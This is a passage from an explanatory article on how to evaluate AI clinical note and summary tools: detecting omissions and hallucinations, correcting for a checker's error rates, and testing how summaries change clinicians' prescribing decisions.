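Both methods miss most notes with an omission. They do worst when a fact is missing from its main place but still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate checks flagged none and the single call flagged four. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, so a doctor could still find it by reading the whole note but would miss it by looking only in the expected section. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately.

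A fact-coverage score also detects hallucinations poorly, because inventing a blood pressure doesn't remove any fact. The coverage score from the separate checks had a paired discrimination of only 0.66 on added or altered content. The single call reached 0.98 but gave no explanation with its score.

Omissions are even harder to detect in real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate checks flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had found no error. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. After the researchers adjusted its threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier audit had missed.

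An imperfect checker can still reveal a trend, though it will make the trend look smaller. Suppose tuning raises the share of notes with an omission from 10% to 20%. A checker that flags 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of the others would flag 4.9% of all notes before tuning and 7.1% after. If the researchers know the checker's two error rates, they can calculate the true shares from the flagged shares.

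This correction fails if tuning changes how easy omissions are to detect. A concise note repeats itself less, so removing a fact from it is less likely to leave a second mention that makes the checker miss the omission. The checker could then find a larger share of the omissions in the tuned notes, which would exaggerate the loss. Clinicians with a list of the facts should therefore check a sample of notes from both the weakest and the strongest tuning.

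Hospitals usually can't change how a vendor tunes its scribe, but they can repeat a simpler test after each update. Biro and colleagues recommend running standardized cases and tracking the software version. A hospital could run each version on the same recorded consultations and count the critical facts it keeps. This would show whether an update had made the notes less complete, but not whether preference tuning was the cause. Biro and colleagues acknowledge that most US health care organizations may be unable to do such testing themselves.

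### Testing what readers decide

Fact recall still depends on someone's judgment of which facts matter. A reader-decision test checks more directly which facts matter by giving clinicians different versions of a summary and comparing their decisions. In the cough and fever case, researchers could randomly give doctors either the smooth note or the complete one, tell them that the patient has returned still coughing, and ask what they would prescribe. The researchers would then compare the share of doctors in each group who chose a penicillin.

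Each doctor should see only one version of a case, because a doctor who also saw the complete note would notice what the smooth one omits. The doctors should also not have met the patient, so that they cannot fill the gap from memory. A randomized trial described by NEJM Clinician used a similar approach, giving some physicians deliberately flawed diagnostic advice. Researchers could instead plant omissions in summaries.

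Such a test can be small if it concentrates on one dangerous omission. Suppose 30% of doctors with the smooth note would prescribe a penicillin, compared with 2% of those with the complete note. About 25 to 30 doctors per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. But this result would apply only to notes with that omission, so researchers also need the fact counts to estimate the harm from tuning. If tuning raised the share of notes that omit a penicillin allergy from 5% to 10%, it would add 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.014 penicillin prescriptions per patient, or about 1.4 per 100 patients with this allergy who return in the same situation.

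Gourabathina and colleagues found that standard measures of summary quality correlated only weakly with readers' treatment decisions, which makes them a poor substitute for testing those decisions. Readers of higher-scoring summaries tended to recommend a visit or further resources less often. The researchers suggest that such summaries may obscure or downplay clinically important details. The degree of compression did not explain the change in decisions either, so controlling for length would not have been enough to predict it.

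Readers' opinions can also differ from their performance. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians with access to the full record answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure, with or without an AI summary. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without it, and took an average of 9.45 minutes with it and 10.30 minutes without. Neither difference was statistically significant, yet all eight said they were likely to use the summaries in practice, and seven thought they would save time.

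This is reassuring about accuracy, but the questions covered heart failure, which the researchers had designed the summaries to cover. Questions chosen in advance can miss an omission that nobody thought to ask about. Researchers could ask physicians to write a treatment plan, which would be harder to score but could reveal whether they had overlooked something they didn't know to look for.

Larger trials could include such tests. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day trial that randomly assigns 284 outpatient physicians to an AI chart summary tool or usual care. Its primary aim is to measure the tool's effect on their cognitive workload. If a trial like this also gave physicians a few standardized cases with known critical facts, it could show whether summaries that ease their work also lead them to miss an allergy or an unfinished investigation.
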